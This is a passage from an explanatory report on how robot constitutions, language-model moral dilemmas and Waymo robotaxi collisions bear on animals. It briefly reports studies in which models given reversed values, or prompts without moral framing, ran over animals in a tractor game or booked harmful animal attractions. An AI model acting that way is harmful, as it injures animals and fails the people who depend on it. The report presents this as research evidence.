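- For questions with pictures, an AI model took photographs of ordinary homes and offices and added something risky, such as a small child or a chainsaw. The researchers also wrote some questions themselves, in which the right answer depends on the picture.
- For questions about injuries, a model turned American hospital records into short stories, such as that of a man slicing carrots without a guard.
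- For dilemmas, a model invented conflicts between rules or took them from science fiction.

The full collection contains about 2.9 million instructions, most of them for training. The evaluation set has 2,273, and people labelled 1,140 items in it.

The researchers also compared 339 sets of rules, which they call constitutions. People wrote some of them, and AI models generated others from the pictures. To see how much the rules affected the results, the researchers repeated the test but told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. The table shows some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

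| Rules | Ordinary test | Test with values reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 64 generated rules | 84.0% | 65.1% |
| 128 generated and amended rules | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline score of 84.3% is the average of the two figures in the last row, so it isn't directly comparable with the 83.6% that the model scored without rules, which comes from the ordinary test alone. Long, specific rules helped most when the model's values were reversed. This comparison somewhat overstates their benefit, because the model without rules answered a different question, about what was desirable.

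The content of the rules made little difference in the ordinary test. The model scored 86.3% with the three-word constitution "Do no harm" and 87.7% with one of almost 300,000 characters, presumably because it relied mostly on what it already knew. Google and OpenAI have since replaced the models in this study with much stronger ones, so the scores are out of date, but it is still hard to tell whether a good result comes from the rules or the model.

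### How little of the test is about animals

Sermanet and colleagues illustrate the benchmark with questions about a child watching a recycling robot, a woman standing on a chair and a school corridor with a wet floor. None of these questions involves a pet. The injury questions are especially unlikely to test for harm to animals, because they are based on records from hospital emergency departments. If someone trips over a cat and breaks a wrist, the hospital records the broken wrist but not what happened to the cat. A model could therefore do very well on these questions and still choose actions that endanger animals.

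The gap affects training too. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics-ER, a model for reasoning about physical tasks, on questions of this kind. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, a new version of the benchmark with AI-generated videos, questions about a robot's physical limits and better coverage of rare injuries. ASIMOV-2.0 also tests whether models understand how severe a risk is, which a robot needs to know to weigh one harm against another. However, the injuries again come from hospital records about people.

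Some of the generated constitutions mention animals, at least indirectly. The first of the 64 rules in the table requires the robot to prioritise the safety of "humans and other living beings", without ranking them. A constitution based on science fiction puts human safety above all other goals. Another rule, which a model wrote after seeing an edited picture, forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

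"Living things" is too broad a term for animals that can suffer. In a live demonstration, a model with the rule "I should avoid harming living things" correctly refused to use a knife on a person's hand, but it also refused to cut an egg. Sermanet and colleagues don't count this as a mistake, since some people object to eating eggs. Taken literally, the rule would also stop a robot from mowing the lawn or chopping fresh basil. LADYBIRD's designers could make exceptions for individual species, but a model given a general rule has to infer which living things its owner means.

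Sermanet and colleagues tried to repair bad rules automatically, using a model to find cases in which a rule would give a bad result and then amend the rule to handle them. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so it might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery. The amended version tells the robot to minimise harm. This allows the surgery, but it replaces an absolute rule with one that weighs harms, which would need a weight for dogs if it covered them too.

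Google DeepMind's robots can use lower-level systems to avoid collisions, as well as relying on the AI model for safety. These systems may keep a robot's arm away from a cat because the cat is an obstacle, but they don't stop the robot from closing the door of a washing machine with a kitten inside. To prevent that, the model has to recognize what is about to happen and factor the harm into its decision, or at least follow a rule that covers the situation.

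### An owner's order, a pet and a child

Suppose an owner tells a home robot to leave the dog in a hot car. Under Asimov's Three Laws, the robot has to obey, because the First Law protects only humans and the Second Law requires obedience unless it would harm one. Under the 64 generated rules, it should probably refuse, because they put the safety of living beings ahead of following instructions. Bendel suggests that a household robot should do what its owner would do. That would not protect this dog, though it seems harmless in the case of spiders.

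In general, a household robot should probably put protecting people from serious harm first, then protecting pets from serious harm, then following the owner's instructions. A dog left in a hot car can suffer badly, while a robot that refuses to leave it there only slightly inconveniences the owner. An owner's authority over a pet also has ethical and usually legal limits. A small child's instructions should carry much less authority than an adult's, so a robot shouldn't put a kitten in the bath just because a toddler asks it to.

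A child's safety comes before a pet's for the same reasons that an adult's does, but children need wider safety margins because they can't judge danger well and may run towards a robot instead of away from it. If a dog snaps at a toddler, the robot should get between them and call an adult, and use force on the dog only if nothing else will protect the child. If the toddler is pulling the dog's ears, the robot should stop the toddler to protect them both, since a dog in pain may bite.

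As with cars, a household robot can put people first and still accept very small risks to them to protect an animal. With a risk threshold, it could stop for a cat while carrying cold water, but not while carrying hot oil past a child. Better still, it could cover the pan and slow down near children and pets, so that it can stop without spilling.

A pet's comfort shouldn't always outrank its owner's instructions either. A cat may hate being held still for its medicine, but the medicine is good for it, and a robot that refused every request that upset an animal couldn't help give it. The robot should be able to help with such tasks, and check with an adult when it can't tell whether an instruction is meant to help the animal. Asking won't protect an animal from a cruel owner, so the robot should refuse to do anything that would clearly cause serious harm.

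Researchers could test this ranking by extending the pictures in the ASIMOV benchmark. They could pair the instruction "close the drawer" with pictures of an empty drawer, a drawer containing a toy kitten, one containing a real kitten, and one with a child's fingers over the edge. Other questions could vary who gives the order and how dangerous it would be to stop. This would be more informative than asking a model in words which species it values, because the robot would have to notice the animal in the picture. The researchers should also report the score on questions involving pets separately, because if pets appeared in only 1% of the questions, a model could get all of them wrong and still score 99%.

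## Language models tested on the same dilemmas

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now help control some robots and vehicles. Google DeepMind uses them to plan robots' tasks, and Waymo trained part of its driving network with Gemini. These models learn from vast amounts of human writing and pick up preferences between people and animals that no engineer wrote down as a rule. Researchers have tested them on the Moral Machine's dilemmas.

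Most models favour humans over pets, some more strongly than people do. These choices are a poor guide to how a model would drive. In a 2026 test, several models spared nearly every animal in their path when their instructions referred to morality, but ran over most of them when researchers removed those references.

### From four models to 75

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the dilemmas into text for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. In a typical prompt, a car with failed brakes could either kill three elderly pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, and the model had to name the better case in one word. Takemoto then calculated the average marginal component effects, the measure Awad and colleagues had used for people. Like people, all four models generally chose to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller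 ones, but PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people more than the other two did. These models are long out of date, but later studies kept the method.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended it to 52 models. The human effect for species is about 0.6, which means that people spared the humans in about 80% of the dilemmas. GPT-4 scored above 0.9, or more than 95%. Llama models with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) scored between 0.5 and 0.6, close to people, while a few small models favoured the pets. Newer versions of a model were not always closer to people than older ones.

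In the 2026 scaling study, Takemoto tested whether size explains such differences. It covered 75 versions of models, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, and 10,000 dilemmas, though models that reason at length before answering did only the first 5,000. The dilemmas varied the same nine factors as the Moral Machine, from species and age to whether the car had to swerve. Takemoto combined the nine effects into one distance between a model and people:

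D = √ Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)²

Here mᵢ is the model's effect for factor i and hᵢ is the human effect. The distance was proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer to people. A model would have to be about a thousand times as large to halve the distance. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Release date made no difference once Takemoto allowed for size, but 95% of the models came from 2024 and 2025, so the analysis could easily have missed a slow trend.

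Models that reasoned at length made choices closer to people's, mainly when the models were small. Takemoto's estimates imply that reasoning narrows this gap by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters, by 9% for one with 100 billion, and not at all for one with 1 trillion.

The distance can't show whether models exaggerate the preference for humans, because it ignores direction. Models with species effects of 0.9 and 0.3 are equally far from the human respondents' 0.6, although the first spares the humans 95% of the time and the second only 65%. A large model can also get closer to people overall by changing its answers about age or sex, without changing its answers about pets.

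### Do models exaggerate the preference for humans?

The human figure is an average over people who disagree, so GPT-4's score does not necessarily show an exaggerated preference for humans. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score 1.0, even if its preference for humans were no stronger than the majority's.

*Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) partly supports this explanation. The researchers applied dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, while the models were answering. This made the models less certain and brought their choices closer to people's. The same change would suit a car badly, because a car that matched people's average choices in this way would sometimes, by chance, hit a person to spare a dog.

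Dilemmas with unequal numbers give stronger evidence of exaggeration than the Moral Machine's species dilemmas, which had equal numbers on each side. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked seven models which of two sinking boats to save. In some dilemmas, one boat held a single human and the other up to 100 dogs or pigs. The models nearly always chose the human, even against 100 animals. American adults also favoured humans, but much less strongly, and children aged five to nine less strongly still.

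So these models favor humans over animals more strongly than people do, at least when death is certain. But their answers, like people's, don't show that they follow strict human priority, since a model that counted a dog as 1/200 of a person would also save one human over 100 dogs.

### Rewording the question

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that in about 75% of the species dilemmas in Takemoto's first study, choosing "Case 1" spared the pets and choosing "Case 2" spared the humans. A model that always answered "Case 2", regardless of the question, would get a species effect of about 0.5, which is close to the human figure. One that always answered "Case 1" would seem to prefer pets just as strongly. The later studies built on the same method, so unless Takemoto corrected the imbalance, it may explain why some small models seemed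 to favour pets.

Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, then reworded them in ways that shouldn't matter, such as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)", swapping their order or changing the punctuation. The table shows how often the answer changed, on average, in dilemmas that differed only in species or only in sex.

| Model | Humans or pets | Men or women |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 88% | 80% |
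| Llama 3, 8 billion | 56% | 67% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 36% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 16% | 70% |

An answer counted as unchanged only if it was the same for the original wording and for two versions of the new one, so pure guessing would count as changed 75% of the time. The largest model was no more consistent than chance when choosing between men and women, but it had a fairly stable preference for humans over pets. It was more consistent about species than about any of the other five factors tested, including the number of victims. Oh and Demberg's conclusion that the models cannot reason about moral dilemmas seems right for most of the factors, but too sweeping for species in the largest model.

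Even that preference was unstable, as 54% of the largest model's answers about species changed when "Case 2" came before "Case 1" on the page. A person would hardly notice the difference, but if a vehicle used the model, an engineer's choice of layout could affect whom the car hits.

Oh and Demberg also asked the models an easy question, whether it was better to kill some pedestrians or to spare them. With the answers labelled "(A)" and "(B)", the smallest Llama model was right 51% of the time, about chance, and the largest was right 94% of the time. Small models therefore fail partly because they can't follow the question. When a model answers at random, no factor affects its choices, so its results differ greatly from people's. The scaling result therefore probably reflects reading ability as well as values.

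These four models date from 2023 and 2024. Today's models are much better at following instructions and may well answer more consistently when a dilemma is reworded, but anyone who reports a model's moral preferences from a single wording should have to show that consistency.

### Does the forced choice create the preference?

The prompts demanded a one-word answer, and the researchers discarded any reply that didn't pick a case. One version of Llama 2 nearly always replied that it could not choose, so Oh and Demberg left it out. For sex and social status, requiring a choice could create the problem Bigman and Gray found with people, who seemed to want discrimination only because they had no way to ask for equal treatment.

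The forced choice probably doesn't create the preference for humans over animals, because the sinking-boat questions included the answer "can't decide" and the models still saved the human. The models did give neutral answers in another test by Jotautaitė and colleagues, in which one dose of medicine could save either a human or a chimpanzee. All seven models called the two choices equally right when the patients had equal mental capacities. But neither test offered the answer that matters most for cars, which is to protect the animal unless this puts people in real danger.

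### Is agreement with people a sensible goal?

A model whose answers are close to the Moral Machine's results agrees with a self-selected sample of mostly young, educated men. Because the distance covers every factor, a model that refused to consider sex, fitness or status would be further from the respondents than one that copied their biases, even though Germany's ethics code forbids cars to weigh such traits.

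Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, show what fully imitating people's choices would involve. They trained a very small network on millions of Moral Machine decisions, and it correctly predicted 77% of the choices in dilemmas outside its training data. They also measured how much the presence of each character changed a group's chance of survival, allowing for group size. A pregnant woman raised it by 12 percentage points, while a criminal lowered it by 10, an elderly woman by 6, a cat by 5 and a homeless person by 4. These are averages over mixed groups, so they don't mean that the network would save a cat rather than an elderly woman. But no carmaker could defend software that gave a group a lower chance of survival because it included an elderly woman.

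People in different countries also disagree about these dilemmas. *Multilingual Trolley Problems for Language Models* reports a test of 1,000 dilemmas in more than 100 languages, in which models agreed with local speakers better in some languages, such as English and Korean, than in others. An owner who speaks another language might therefore get a robot with different priorities.

Agreement with human answers is still useful as a rough check. If a model often chose to kill people to spare pets, its makers should find out why before using it in a vehicle. But a slightly closer match to human answers is no reason to think a model would drive more safely.

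### Farmed animals, pets and chimpanzees

Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They classified 49% of the statements about fur as wrong, compared with 28% of those about meat, which roughly matches the greater acceptance of meat than fur in Western custom.

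That collection left out cats and dogs, so the researchers compared pets with farmed animals in a separate test. They asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. For pigs, cows and chickens, an average of 59% of the continuations were approving or raised no objection. For cats, dogs and dolphins, the models refused 95% of the time. The test was small and the models are now old. It was also mostly about food, where law and custom treat pigs and dogs differently, so it doesn't show that a car would brake less for a pig. But a pig hit by a car can suffer as much as a dog, so there would be no good reason for a model to carry this distinction over to driving.

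The answers to the chimpanzee questions suggest that the models may rank patients by mental capacity more than by species. When the chimpanzee was the more capable patient, five of the seven models preferred to save it, whereas people put the human first in every comparison. The models' preference looks less speciesist, but nearly all of them also preferred a more capable human to a less capable one, much more strongly than people did. Favoring some humans over others in this way is the main danger of graded weights. The models may have used mental capacity only because the questions drew attention to it.

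### Training a model towards a stated rule

If a model's preferences are unsuitable, its makers can try to train it to have better ones. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) made two versions of GPT-4o. They trained both on worked solutions to economic games in which two players can cooperate or take advantage of each other. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own payoff, while the "moral" version also gave weight to the Kantian question of what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

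The researchers then asked about self-driving cars, using questions from the studies by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. In one question, the buyer is in the car with a relative or a co-worker, and the car must kill either both of them or 20 pedestrians. The table shows the average willingness, from 0 to 100, to buy a car that saves the most lives.

| Other passenger | People | GPT-4o | "Rational" version | "Moral" version |
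|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | 27 | 65.8 | 20 | 65.9 |
| Co-worker | 36.5 | 71.4 | 87.5 | 67 |

Training on games with no cars in them clearly changed the model's answers about cars, but it did not reliably give the model the rule that the researchers had in mind. Lu and colleagues see the moral version as applying one rule to everybody, which is plausible, though ordinary GPT-4o was already nearly as consistent. Their view that the rational version responds to personal stakes is harder to accept. A self-interested buyer should want the car that protects its passengers, but the rational version's willingness to buy that car was 0 with a family member aboard and about 1 with a co-worker.

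None of these questions involved animals, and the Kantian rule doesn't settle how to treat them. Asking "What if everyone braked hard for dogs?" is useful, but the answer depends on how much a dog's life is worth. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) directly trains models towards compassion for animals. Its main test is a set of 26 written questions, so a good score would show that a model reasons kindly about animals, but not necessarily that it acts kindly towards them.

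### What models do when they are driving

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested models' actions rather than their opinions. Nine models each controlled two tractors in a text-based game about harvesting corn. When an animal blocked the way, the autopilot stopped and the model had to choose whether to drive over it without penalty, swerve, or leave the pasture by a longer route. Swerving usually used 2 units of fuel from a tank of about 200, and each tractor had enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting anything. No person was in danger, so the trade-off was between an animal's life and a slight inconvenience.

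Hitting a rock would have used up 10 units of fuel, and the models avoided almost every one, so they understood the controls. When the instructions listed morality among the goals but didn't mention animals, GPT-5.6 Terra ran over the animal in 0.4% of encounters and GPT-4o mini did so in 98.8%. Terra also brought in the best harvest, so sparing the animals reduced its harvest very little.

Five of six reasoning models killed the animal in fewer than 6% of encounters when the instructions mentioned morality, but all six did so in more than 84% when they didn't. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked, while keeping the moral goal, raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4% to 39%. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect. This is worrying for vehicles because any real system would need far more than four lines of operating instructions.

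All nine models killed wild animals, such as opossums and boars, more often than farmed ones. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were protecting the farmer's property. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour would fit this, since it also steered around hay bales to avoid damaging them. On a road, the same tendency would protect a dog better than a fox. The written test showed the opposite pattern, with the models defending the killing of farmed animals, but the non-farmed animals in that test were cats, dogs and dolphins.

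Results on one test of actions may not even predict results on another. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models book trips for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. Choosing at random would have avoided harmful attractions 65% of the time. The best model avoided them 64.7% of the time and the worst about 19%, partly because the researchers had made the harmful option the closest match to each request. Telling the models that they worked for an ethical travel company raised the scores by 17 to 77 percentage points. Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel test and worst on the tractor test.

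Playing a text game about a tractor is very different from driving a car. In the game, the models read that a pig was ahead and could answer without time pressure, whereas a car has to recognise the pig and respond within a second or so. In a car, a model's reply might also pass through a planner or a safety check before the car acted on it. Companies that use these models should therefore test the whole vehicle, with the exact instructions it will use on the road.

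Designers also need to decide what a vehicle does when the model doesn't answer. A content filter stopped Claude Opus 5 from replying in 26.5% of its encounters on the farm, so the researchers left the model out of the results. The game treated any unusable reply as a decision to drive on, which meant running over the animal. A refusal can be left blank in a survey, but a moving vehicle still has to do something, and its designers should usually make it slow down.

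## The record of robotaxis and animals on public roads

Robotaxis have run over cats and dogs, but no one has shown in any of the best-known cases that a car hit an animal to protect a person. The most famous victim, the San Francisco cat KitKat, died because a Waymo car drove off while he was underneath it. Waiting a few more seconds would have endangered nobody. Waymo's cars injure people far less often than human drivers do, but no one knows whether they also hit fewer animals, because hardly anyone counts the small animals that human drivers run over.

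### The dog that the car detected

In 2023, a Waymo car in San Francisco detected a small dog that had run out of a homeless encampment, but hit and killed it. Guzman (2023), in *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'*, reports that the car was travelling at about 23 mph around midday on 21 May when the dog came out from behind a parked vehicle. The safety driver reported being unable to see the dog. The collision slightly damaged the car, and the report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles lists the dead dog under property damage.

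Of the well-known cases, this one is closest to the dilemmas philosophers discuss, because a moving car met an animal with very little warning. But nothing in Guzman's account suggests another car was close behind, so braking probably wouldn't have put anyone at much risk. Waymo said its system identified the dog but could not avoid it. That statement leaves open whether the software predicted that the dog would stop, or detected too late that it wouldn't.

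### Four accounts of KitKat's death

KitKat was a cat who lived at Randa's Market, a shop on 16th Street in San Francisco's Mission District. At about 11:40 p.m. on 27 October 2025, a Waymo car stopped outside to pick up passengers. As it left, its right rear tyre ran over him. He crawled back to the pavement, and a bartender took him to an animal hospital, where he died.

Three days later, Waymo told the news site Mission Local (2025) that a cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". The next morning, two witnesses gave the site a different account. In November, Waymo filed a crash report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The copy from NHTSA (2025) leaves out the exact date and street, but the time and the details match KitKat's death. The New York Times published surveillance footage on 5 December, according to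 OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns*. KQED's *Death, Robotaxis, and a Cat Named KitKat* describes the footage and an interview with a bystander, Meg Brigman.

| Account | Before the car moved | As the car left |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's statement, October | The car had stopped for passengers | A cat darted underneath |
| Two witnesses, October | The cat sat in front of the car for about seven seconds, then walked underneath | The right rear tyre ran over the cat as it headed for the pavement |
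| Waymo's federal report, November | The cat sat partly under the front right corner, and moved further under when a pedestrian crouched and reached for it | The pedestrian stepped back, the car left and its right rear tyre hit the cat |
| Footage and bystander, December | Brigman bent down beside the car to coax the cat out | The car pulled forward |

Waymo's federal report is much closer to the witnesses' account than to the company's first statement. Joe Eskenazi, Mission Local's managing editor, told KQED that both versions could be true, since a cat can sit in front of a car and then dart beneath it. But the company's statement left out the more important fact that the cat had been in front of the stationary car for several seconds. The omission matters because a car has almost no chance of avoiding a cat that runs under a moving wheel.

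The accounts still differ on where the bystander was when the car left. Waymo's report says the pedestrian had already stepped back onto the pavement. Brigman recalled being so close that she "didn't expect it to drive away", and KQED says the car didn't appear to sense either the cat or the person crouching in front of it. The difference matters because a person with an arm near the front wheel is in danger too. Waymo's video would probably show which account is right, but the company declined to give it to Mission Local.

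None of these accounts describes a conflict between the cat's safety and anyone else's. The passengers had just boarded and hadn't fastened their seatbelts, so a short wait would, if anything, have been slightly safer for them. Strict human priority and a risk threshold would both have allowed the car to wait, and a weighted-harm planner that gave a cat even a tiny weight would have ranked waiting above driving over it. The car drove off as though the space beneath it were empty, so how much a cat's life is worth has little to do with why KitKat died.

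### An animal underneath the car

Robotaxis generally have no sensors on their undersides, because dirt would soon cover them. After KitKat's death, Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, told Mission Local that the car had almost certainly detected the cat in front of it but could not detect him once he was underneath. She said that robotaxis have no memory and, unlike very young children, do not understand that something still exists when it is out of sight. She called the accident "100 percent foreseeable".

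The claim about memory is probably too broad, since driving software commonly keeps estimating a pedestrian's position after they walk behind a parked van. But that situation is routine in driving, and a company may never have extended the tracking to an animal beneath its own car.

If that is the gap, software could close much of it without new sensors. When a cat disappears under the front bumper, the car could stay stopped until its cameras detect the cat coming out. If nothing comes out after a minute, the car could prompt a passenger or a remote worker to check. It would sometimes wait for a cat that had already left undetected, but this would only delay a trip. The car could also stay stopped when somebody crouches and reaches towards a front wheel, even if the software can't identify what they are reaching for.

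A human driver might have killed KitKat too, since a cat sitting against the bumper is hard to see from the driver's seat. But a driver who had noticed him would probably have understood where he had gone, and Brigman could have shouted or knocked on the window.

In 2023, a robotaxi with the same weakness injured a woman in San Francisco. A human driver knocked her into the path of the robotaxi, which was run by General Motors' company Cruise, and it hit her. According to Mission Local, the car did not detect her beneath it and dragged her about 20 feet at 7 mph. She reportedly suffered broken arms and legs and a head injury. California suspended Cruise's driverless service, and the company later closed.

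Cruise's car had just been in a violent collision, which was a strong reason to stop and stay still, while Waymo's had detected no impact before it pulled away. But in both cases, software moved the car without confirming that no person or animal was underneath. Scott Moura, an engineering professor at Berkeley, thinks the lack of sensors under the cars contributed to both incidents. A check that protects cats could therefore also protect a toddler who crawls under a car after a ball, which makes it much easier to justify than a measure that helps only animals.

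### A dog in San Francisco and a duck in Austin

On the evening of 30 November 2025, a Waymo car carrying a family ran over a small unleashed dog in San Francisco. The matching crash report from NHTSA (2025) records only that the front right of the car hit a "domestic animal" in its lane at 20 mph and injured it. The report omits where the dog came from and whether the car braked, details that Waymo includes in some of its other reports.

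According to KQED, the dog had severe pelvic injuries and its owners decided to have it put down. Waymo reportedly offered to help with the medical bills and to pay for the adoption of a new pet. One passenger wrote on Reddit that a human driver might not have avoided the dog either, but would have responded differently to a bump and a car full of screaming people. It seems fair to judge the response separately from the collision, since the company controlled the response even if the collision was unavoidable.

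The next well-known case came in spring 2026, when a car belonging to Avride, a company that tests automated cars in Austin, killed a mother duck near her nest by the lake in Mueller Lake Park. In *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*, Landymore (2026) quotes a resident, Lewis Pierce, who wrote that the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all". Pierce said that there was a person in the driver's seat with no hands on the wheel, and that the car drove on afterwards.

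Pierce also accused the car of ignoring a stop sign. Avride checked its data and replied that the car had stopped completely at every relevant sign. Data from the car can correct a witness's honest mistake, which is an advantage over most crashes with human drivers. But Avride held the data and chose which findings to publish, and its reply about stop signs doesn't explain why the car failed to stop for the duck.

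While it investigated, Avride temporarily routed its cars away from the roads around the lake. Passengers had slightly longer trips, and the ducks faced less danger. Rerouting protects ducks that the sensors would miss, and nobody has to decide how hard a car should brake for one. But a company has to know where the animals are, and Avride acted only after a duck had died and the neighbours had complained.

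### How many animals Waymo has hit

By early December 2025, public records listed at least 14 collisions between Waymo's cars and animals since 2021. *Waymo Faces Scrutiny Over Animal Collisions and Accountability Concerns* (2025), an article on a website about cats that credits an animal advocacy group, says that five were fatal. This is a weak source. The number of deaths could also well be higher, because injured animals may run away and die without being found.

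Federal reports from 2026 add at least four collisions (NHTSA, 2026). In January, a Waymo car hit a raccoon that ran in front of it at about 3 a.m. in Del Valle, Texas. In May, a car hit a domestic animal that had run into a Los Angeles junction, and another collision that month involved a deer in Burlingame, California. The fourth report, which NHTSA received in July, covers an animal hit at 11:18 p.m. These collisions bring the total to at least 18, or at least 19 if the earlier count left out the 30 November collision with a dog. That omission seems likely because Waymo didn't file the report until December.

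In September 2025, a Waymo car in Austin was travelling at 26 mph on a narrow street when it hit a domestic animal that had come out from behind a parked vehicle (NHTSA, 2025). Two other NHTSA reports describe similar collisions, one in Austin that month at 16 mph and one in Phoenix in May at 20 mph. The raccoon and the deer were on faster roads, where the cars were travelling at 49 and 48 mph. Braking from 48 mph takes nearly six times the distance of braking from 20 mph, so animals may be in more danger as robotaxis spread beyond city streets.

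All these descriptions come from Waymo, and NHTSA publishes them without endorsement. They are probably reliable about times and speeds, which the cars record, but less useful for judging whether a car should have slowed down earlier, since they usually begin when the animal enters the road.

### Why there is no fair comparison with human drivers

The company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so eighteen collisions is about one every 15 million miles. How this rate compares with that of human drivers depends almost entirely on which human figure one chooses.

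Goodall's figure of 256,000 crashes with wildlife is for 2000, when Americans drove about 2.7 trillion miles. That is about one crash every 11 million miles, which would make Waymo slightly better than human drivers. But if human drivers kill a million animals a day, an estimate Bendel cites, they kill one about every 7,500 miles, and Waymo would look about 2,000 times better. According to Mission Local, human drivers in the United States probably hit more than a million animals a year.

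Neither comparison is fair. Many of the reported wildlife crashes involve deer on country roads, but Waymo drives mainly in cities. The figure of a million animals a day includes small animals that nobody reports. Waymo's count of 18 collisions is a minimum, and it includes some that happened with a safety driver on board, such as the one in 2023, while the 271.3 million miles exclude such trips.

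The federal reports can't supply a better rate. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies don't have to report how far their cars drive, so the agency cannot adjust crash counts for distance. The rules cover crashes that injure someone or cause certain property damage, so a collision with a squirrel that leaves no mark on the car may never appear in the data. In June 2025, NHTSA relaxed the rules for crashes that cause only minor damage.

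*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, describes the same problem with ordinary crashes. Human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes, while companies report nearly every one that qualifies, and a light knock to an expensive sensor can push the damage over the reporting threshold. The institute had to clean up the data before comparing driverless cars with human drivers. The gap in reporting must be much wider for animals, since few drivers would report hitting a pigeon.

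NHTSA's analysis of automated-vehicle crashes doesn't separate animals from people. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) sorts 1,437 crashes of automated cars and other light vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025, and puts 21 of them in a single "Pedestrian / Animal" category. An analyst would have to go back to the individual reports to learn whether automated cars were getting better at avoiding dogs.

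A fairer comparison would use footage from human-driven cars on the same streets at the same hours. Taxi and delivery companies that already record their trips could supply it, and researchers could then compare how many cats and dogs robotaxis and human-driven cars hit per million miles. Until somebody does this, a claim that robotaxis are better or worse for animals than human drivers is mostly a guess.

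### What Waymo's safety figures measure

The evidence about people is much better. Waymo regularly compares its driverless cars' crash rate with a human benchmark, the rate at which human drivers would crash over the same distance in the same cities. It takes the human figures from police records, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the streets where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also allows for the 32% that people don't report.

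| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 82% fewer |
| A pedestrian was injured | 93% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, while the benchmark predicts 93. Waymo did the calculation itself, but it publishes the data so that others can check the result.

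Every row counts either injuries to people or airbag deployments, so a crash that kills a dog without causing either has no effect on the improvement shown for Waymo. The federal form has a similar limitation. Waymo's report of KitKat's death notes that the cat did not survive, but the entry for injuries reads "No Injured Reported".

Waymo's comparison is still some reason for optimism, because a car that notices pedestrians early in the dark may also notice a dog. But a pedestrian is much bigger than a cat, and Waymo has had a much stronger incentive to avoid pedestrians. The company responded to the death of a pet in the November collision by citing its injury record, which doesn't measure how well its cars avoid animals.

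Waymo does include animals in another measure, the share of its crashes in which the collision changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. That share is 41% overall, and Waymo explains that such a small change usually means only dents and scratches. In the notes to its March 2025 data, Waymo (2025) says it examined three crashes with small animals and judged that all three belonged in this group. NHTSA (2024) has the report of one, which happened at 4:37 a.m., and a second NHTSA report covers another, which happened at 10:36 p.m.

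The classification is correct as physics. If the car and the animal move together after the impact, the car's change in speed is

Δv = v × m / (M + m)

where v is the car's speed, M its mass and m the mass of the animal. When a car of 2,200 kg hits a 10 kg dog at 25 mph, the car slows by about 0.1 mph. The animal would have to weigh about 90 kg to slow it by 1 mph. Meanwhile the dog's own speed changes by almost 25 mph, which may well kill it.

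Waymo leaves pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists out of this measure, presumably because a car's change in speed is little guide to what happened to them. In the same update that added the three animals, Waymo removed a crash from the group because it involved a motorcycle. The reason for leaving out motorcyclists applies at least as well to dogs. Waymo could report animal collisions separately, including the species and whether the animal survived.

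### A child in Santa Monica and the perfect driver

Waymo's second human benchmark is a simulated driver, which it compares with its car in a particular crash. The model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict"), represents a driver who is never tired or distracted, a higher standard than the average person meets. After the 2023 collision with the dog, Waymo reconstructed the event in a simulation and concluded that the crash was unavoidable.

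Waymo made a similar argument after one of its cars hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off on 23 January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

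If the model is right, the car's quick reaction spared the child a much worse injury, since an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. This is a good reason to doubt that a human would have done better once the child appeared.

Critics question how the car was driving before that. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it had been cautious enough, given the school, the hour and the other children nearby. A careful parent who sees double-parked cars outside a school may already be driving very slowly. Waymo apparently compared its car with a hypothetical driver in the same place at the same speed, so the comparison can't show whether that speed was sensible.

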